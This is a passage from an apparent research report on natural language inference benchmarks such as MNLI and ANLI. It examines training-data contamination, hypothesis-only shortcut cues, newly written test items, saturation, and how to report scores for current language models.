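| MNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 |
| ANLI round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 |

If seeing the text in training helped models cope with damage, scores on ANLI's first two rounds should have dropped least, but they were among those that dropped most. Within each set, scores dropped about as much on items whose premise was in the training data as on the rest. Of 80 such comparisons, seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

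The search could miss leaked test items. It covers only OLMo 2's pre-training data, because no index of OLMo 3's data existed yet, and it detects only word-for-word copies. The index leaves out the separate dataset that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists for a later stage called mid-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 5% of OLMo 3's mid-training text is Flan data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's developers had removed the training, validation and test items of evaluation benchmarks from Flan.

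If MNLI's labelled training pairs got past that filter, the OLMo models could have learned the habits of MNLI's workers without seeing any test items. That would help to explain how two base models match a fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with no solved examples. This is only a guess, but OLMo 3 32B's results fit it. With the premise deleted, the model keeps 39% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, for an accuracy of about 56%. That is slightly better than the word-count classifier, which was trained on MNLI's hypotheses.

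### Deleting the clues instead

The shortcut explanation predicts more specifically that damaging an item should lower scores less when the hypothesis gives the label away. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. When they deleted the nouns from MNLI, scores fell less on easy items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for the 7B model and 2.0 for Qwen. When they removed the premise, the gap grew to 18.1 and 17.0 points for the two OLMo models.

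The next test kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", "no" and "never". The doctor pair became "doctor paid actor painting" and "doctor paid actor", which looks like entailment. This time, scores fell more on the easy items than on the hard ones, by 2.3 to 4.4 points for the three models. If the models had memorized the items, we would not expect this reversal.

The pattern is clear only for those three models. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, the opposite of the prediction, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference under any kind of damage. The researchers don't know why. They say these models may rely on clues that the study's simple classifier misses, such as words shared by premise and hypothesis. They also can't rule out that models with secret training data have memorized MNLI.

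### 368 new items

Newly written items avoid that problem, because no model can have trained on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from articles and news summaries added to Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. They dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive words with OLMo's data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not part of the comparison, wrote a true, a neutral and a false hypothesis for each premise in two styles. In one, they followed MNLI's instructions and imitated examples from its training set. In the other, they were told to avoid the best-known clues to the label, such as negation in false hypotheses.

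Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without knowing the intended label. The researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. That left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without clues, and 52 pairs made from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article.

| Model | Intact, MNLI style | Intact, clue-free | R without nouns, MNLI style / clue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style / clue-free |
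|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50 / 42 | not run |

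When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the clue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs are left, all seven models that the researchers tested keep more on the clue-free items. The items didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models can't be remembering them. This is the best evidence that shortcuts explain the pattern.

The MNLI-style items probably contain stronger clues to the label than MNLI does. The hypothesis-only classifier gets 65.5% on them, 11 points more than on MNLI, and 41.9% on the clue-free items. Text written by language models gives away the label more often than text written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three models recreate part of SNLI under the original instructions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to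 96% on the new versions, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

The clue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the styles differ in more than their clues. Most items had only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

The new items are nearly useless for ranking models. Every model scores between 93% and 100% on the intact versions. Calculated from the published percentages, OLMo 3 7B got 305 of the 316 written items right, and Grok 4.7, the best of the eight on ANLI, got 304. Scores on the 148 clue-free items span 4.8 points, or seven items. At this accuracy, a test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more, even when the models answer the same items.

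The items are easy partly because the task itself is simple. A 7-billion-parameter model can now easily judge a clear hypothesis against a short factual sentence, and writing new sentences of the same kind removes leaks without making the items harder.

The filter makes the set even easier. Volunteers' labels matched the intended ones on 85.6% of the generated items they labelled, so the filter removed about one item in seven for disagreement alone. Some of those items had wrong labels, and others were the borderline cases on which models still make mistakes. A model that gets 97% of the agreed items and 60% of the rest right would score about 92% on the unfiltered set, close to the best models' scores on MNLI, and 97% after filtering.

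### What shortcuts do to a gap between two models

If a model works out the correct label for a share *a* of the items and, on the rest, follows clues that are right with probability *h*, its accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. If another model uses the same clues equally well, the gap between the two scores is the difference in their values of *a* multiplied by (1 − *h*).

With no clues, h is one third, and a model that infers 90% of the answers beats one that infers 50% by 26.7 points. With h at 54.3%, the figure for MNLI, the lead shrinks to 18.3 points because the weaker model gains more from the clues. On ANLI, with h at about 42.5%, the lead is 23 points. The clues in MNLI remove nearly a third of the gap, and those in ANLI about a seventh. This calculation assumes that clues are as common on the items a model can't work out as on the others, which may not be true.

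If only the weaker model has learned the clues, it can outscore the stronger one. A model that infers 60% of the answers and follows MNLI's clues on the rest scores 81.7%, while one that infers 70% and guesses the rest scores 80.0%.

Clues in the hypothesis explain little of OLMo 3 7B's seven-point lead over GPT-4o on MNLI. Without the premise, OLMo scores about 51% and GPT-4o about 46%. By the formula, that five-point difference in h accounts for one or two points on the intact items. A more likely cause is familiarity with where MNLI's workers drew the line between neutral and contradiction.

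Comparing models on items with and without obvious clues can show how much of the gap between them depends on clues. Gururangan and colleagues split MNLI's matched test items into easy and hard by the same kind of rule and retested three systems of the time. DIIN, the strongest, beat the weakest by 5.0 points on all the items, 2.3 on the easy ones and 8.3 on the hard ones. However, the hard items also contain clues, which point to the wrong label. If "no" usually signals contradiction, the hard items containing it are those with a different label, so a model that relies on the clue does worse than chance on them.

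DIIN scored 23.5 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones. On a similar split of the development section, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones, a difference of 6.2 points. A strong model in 2026 evidently gets most of MNLI's hard items right by using both sentences, though it relies on the clues when the nouns are missing.

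## Do these tests belong in an evaluation suite today?

Companies that build large language models have mostly stopped reporting scores on these tests. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) listed the 52 benchmarks they found in official announcements and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to August 2025. These range from school mathematics to questions about video, and none is an NLI set. The list leaves out the ANLI scores that OpenAI published with GPT-3, because its OpenAI coverage starts with GPT-3.5, and those in Microsoft's Phi-3 report, because it covers only the three companies.

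Academic collections can also omit NLI. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. None of the 56 is SNLI, MNLI, HANS or ANLI. Fourteen come from HELM, a large Stanford evaluation project, and include law school admission questions and school mathematics problems but no NLI set.

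Researchers still use the sets to study small models and fine-tuning. The EleutherAI evaluation harness, free software that many research groups use to run benchmarks, includes ANLI and MNLI, so adding them takes little work. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses ANLI's second round as one of ten tests. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) includes ANLI, MNLI and RTE among 30 tasks.

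### Reasons for dropping them and for keeping them

Deveci and Ataman found that a company tends to stop reporting a benchmark once its models score high on it, because the benchmark no longer separates the models. They set the threshold for a high score at 80%. At least one company's models had passed that threshold on 27 of the 52 benchmarks they studied. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024.

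They don't discuss NLI, but their account fits it well. Prompted models have scored about 89% on MNLI, 91% on a sample of SNLI and 90% on HANS. Only ANLI is still below the line, and Grok 4.7's score of 77.9% on it is not far below. The line is crude for test sets with disputed labels, where no model can reach 100%.

Deveci and Ataman report that the three companies adopted no new benchmarks for reading comprehension or common sense after 2023, although the paper's own list includes one from 2025, a question set in twelve languages. They suggest that companies now prefer tests closer to what customers pay for, such as coding and using software tools.

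Madaan and colleagues make the main case for keeping NLI. They argue that the sets separate models of different sizes, that accuracy rises as a model trains, and that not all of the sets are saturated. They also see promise in tracking how closely a model's probabilities match the spread of human answers. Their evidence stops at Llama 3.1 405B, so it supports using the sets on models up to that level more than on 2026 models.

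Continuity is another reason to keep them, though a limited one. Deveci and Ataman complain that companies choose different benchmarks, and change them between models, so outsiders can rarely compare one company's models with another's. The NLI sets are public, and MNLI scores go back to 2017. But the test procedure changed with the move from fine-tuning to prompting, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable.

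### What would an NLI score add?

A suite gains little from a test that ranks models the same way its other tests do. To examine this overlap, Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning or knowledge. They ranked the 53 models on each benchmark and computed the rank correlation for every pair. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark.

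On the capability benchmarks, excluding summarization, the two kinds of pair agreed equally well on average, to two decimal places. The difference was also within 0.01 of zero among models released before October 2024 and among those released after.

They got a similar answer when they predicted which questions each model would get right, first with one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks and then with a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning set paired with a knowledge set, and by 0.016 for two reasoning sets.

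An NLI test that worked well would probably rank models much as other benchmarks do, so adding it to a suite that already has mathematics and general knowledge questions would change the ranking little. The scores that Liu and colleagues report for Alibaba's Qwen3 family are consistent with this.

| Model | ANLI round 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.5% | 63.1% |
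| Qwen3 4B | 41.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.0% | 81.7% |

ANLI and MMLU both rank the five models in order of size. MMLU separates the three smallest far better, with gaps of 13.7 and 10.0 points against 4.5 and 2.0 for ANLI. Above 4 billion parameters, ANLI has the wider gaps, 8.0 and 4.5 points against 5.1 and 3.5. But the ANLI scores are all multiples of half a point, so they may rest on only 200 items, in which case the ANLI gap between the two largest models is within sampling error.

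The finding may be weaker for models of similar strength. Desai's models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so general differences in ability can dominate the results of every test. The researchers say their analysis doesn't remove this common factor. Two tests that rank a small model and a huge one in the same order may still rank two large models differently.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a test measures something new, either. MNLI and ANLI disagree about the eight models in the November 2026 comparison, but the cause seems to be more answer bias and label boundaries than a separate ability. Desai and colleagues similarly found that using the same kind of scoring predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same thing (0.275 against 0.138 in a regression on both).

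The company reports for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also include BBQ, a social bias test closely related to NLI. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text, which an NLI annotator would call neutral. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

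### Why the discriminability scores don't share a scale

Qian and colleagues rated fifteen benchmarks, which vary greatly in discriminability score, their measure of how widely a test spreads models out. The table shows four of them, with the lowest and highest model scores and a measure of whether larger models in a family beat smaller ones, for which a value above 0.6 is good.

| Benchmark | Discriminability | Range of scores | Capability alignment |
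|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.74 | 0% to 53% | 0.85 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 0.40 | 27% to 71% | 0.36 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.16 | 49% to 87% | 0.62 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.11 | 56% to 95% | 0.87 |

The November 2026 scores of 0.14 for ANLI and 0.09 for MNLI aren't directly comparable with Qian's scores, so they don't show that ANLI beats ARC or that MNLI comes last. Qian's eleven models include several with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, while the smallest in the November comparison has 7 billion. Leaving out weak models narrows the spread and raises the mean, and both lower the score.

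MNLI shows how large this effect can be. The formula gives 0.25 for the plain-prompt scores of the eight models that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2024, compared with 0.09 for the November 2026 models. The sentences and labels were the same, but the prompts and the number of items differed. A fair comparison would require running the NLI sets on Qian's eleven models.

A high discriminability score also isn't enough to show that a benchmark is worth including. ARC has the lowest discriminability of the fifteen benchmarks but the best capability alignment, partly because larger models have few chances to get questions wrong on an easy test. MMLU-Pro separates the models well, but its alignment score falls in the range that Qian and colleagues consider a significant quality problem.

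They also offer a possible remedy for weak benchmarks. They kept only the 35% of items that scored best on their own measures and got nearly the same ranking of models as with the full set (a Kendall correlation of 0.93). Three base models not used to choose the items moved by one place on average. Nobody seems to have tried this on MNLI, where it could remove the thousands of items that every strong model gets right. But it could also favour the disputed items, since those are the ones on which strong models still differ.

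### Tracking a model while it trains

An NLI dataset is useful during training only while the model's score is rising from chance towards its ceiling. Madaan's 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS after 2 trillion tokens, yet the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scores almost 89% on MNLI. Developers of a model that size may therefore see scores stay at chance for much of the run, rise fairly quickly, and then level off.

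Of the five sets, alphaNLI is the safest choice for this purpose. Its accuracy rose most steadily in both of Madaan's training runs, though it levels off at around 85%. For a small model, the probability of the correct answer is worth recording alongside the accuracy. None of the sets is good for comparing checkpoints that are close together.

### Comparing small models

MNLI and ANLI can both rank small models, but at different levels of ability. MNLI scores of recent models with 3 to 9 billion parameters range from about 50% to nearly 90%, although differences in prompts account for some of that spread. ANLI scores are close to their floor for models below about 4 billion parameters.

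Tests on which models score no better than chance can distort an average over several tests. Liu and colleagues trained two models with the Qwen3 0.6B design from scratch, adding to one a training objective that keeps its internal representations of words from all pointing the same way. The extra objective raised the average over ten tests from 34.8 to 36.0, while the ANLI score fell from 34.0% to 32.0%. Both ANLI scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Without ANLI, the average would have risen by 1.5 points instead of 1.2. Dropping a test after seeing its result would be cherry-picking, so researchers should check beforehand that models of the size they plan to train can beat chance on it.

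### Checking fine-tuned classifiers

The old tests are most useful for evaluating fine-tuned classifiers, because they come with large training sets and a long record of results. Je and Raffel trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 to 5,000 examples of each task and compared its best accuracy with its accuracy before training.

| Set | Before training | Best after training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 64% | 87% |
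| ANLI | 39% | 74% |
| RTE | 26% | 88% |

In Nangia and Bowman's experiment, BERT reached only 76.4% on MNLI with 5,000 training examples. Llama scores more than ten points higher, whereas models trained on the full 393,000 pairs had clustered near 90% by 2019. Limiting the training data therefore restores some of MNLI's ability to separate models, at least those from different generations.

Models need more training examples to improve on ANLI than on MNLI. Je and Raffel score each task by how early in the range of training sizes models improve on it, where 1 means almost at once. ANLI scores 0.18, the second lowest of the 30 tasks, and MNLI scores 0.42.

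The untrained model's 26% on RTE is below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, since RTE normally has two labels. Je and Raffel counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, and the model was probably answering in some other form. If so, part of the apparent gain from training came from learning the answer format.

Results also vary with the random choice of training examples. When Je and Raffel repeated their experiments with two other seeds, accuracy on the typical task moved by almost 3 points with 50 examples and by about 1 point with 5,000. A one-point difference between two classifiers on MNLI exceeds the sampling error of 9,815 items, but it means little if each classifier was trained only once. HANS is a useful companion test because a classifier trained on MNLI can score well on MNLI while relying on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

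### Comparing frontier models

There is little reason to use SNLI, MNLI or alphaNLI to rank the strongest models. Disputed labels account for much of the remaining error, and the differences between strong models depend heavily on the prompt. Desai and colleagues drop a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best model and the median one is under 5% of the scoring range. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages and the closest benchmark to NLI in their collection. MNLI would pass this test on the November 2026 scores, with a gap of 8 points, but only because some strong models did badly with the prompt used, and a screen based only on spread can't detect this.

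ANLI scores still vary enough to be useful, from 51% to 78% in the same comparison. A developer could use ANLI to check a new model, since a sudden drop from the previous version's score would suggest a fault in training or prompting. It is a poor basis for choosing between two companies' models, since it ranks GPT-4o above DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Newly written inference items don't necessarily separate models better. All eight models scored between 93% and 100% on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new sentence pairs. The phrasal constructions in *Beyond Memorization* (2025) are harder. Llama 3 70B scored 74% on them, but one solved example from the set added ten points. The proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) look more promising for testing strong models, though they test formal logic instead of an ordinary reader's judgment.

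### How to report a score

Anyone who does publish scores on these sets can avoid most of the problems described in earlier sections by following a few rules.

1. Give ANLI as three scores, one per round, with the number of items in each, since the rounds had different opponents. For every set, name the section used and the number of labels.

2. Fix the prompt and the number of solved examples before scoring any model, and take the examples from the set's own training data. Six is a sensible number for three labels, because each label can appear twice. Desai and colleagues saw why balance matters when they tested a small Phi model on a set of online comments that were 89% "False". Without an instruction on how to answer, its predictions drifted towards an even split as they added evenly split examples. NLI labels are nearly balanced, so the examples should be too.

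3. Report raw accuracy and, where the model's probabilities are available, centred accuracy. If the probabilities are hidden, give the share of answers that went to each label. State whether the model reasoned first.

4. Give a confidence interval for each score and a paired one for each comparison. If only model A is right on b items and only model B on c items, out of n, then A's lead is (b − c) / n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n. With b = 162, c = 126 and n = 1,200, the lead is 3.0 points and the standard error 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Publishing each model's answer to every item lets other people make the same comparison later.

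5. Include a hypothesis-only baseline, preferably in two forms: a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses, and the tested model itself with the premise deleted. The model's own score without the premise shows how far it can get on clues in the wording.

6. Split HANS by label and publish the accuracy for each of the thirty templates.
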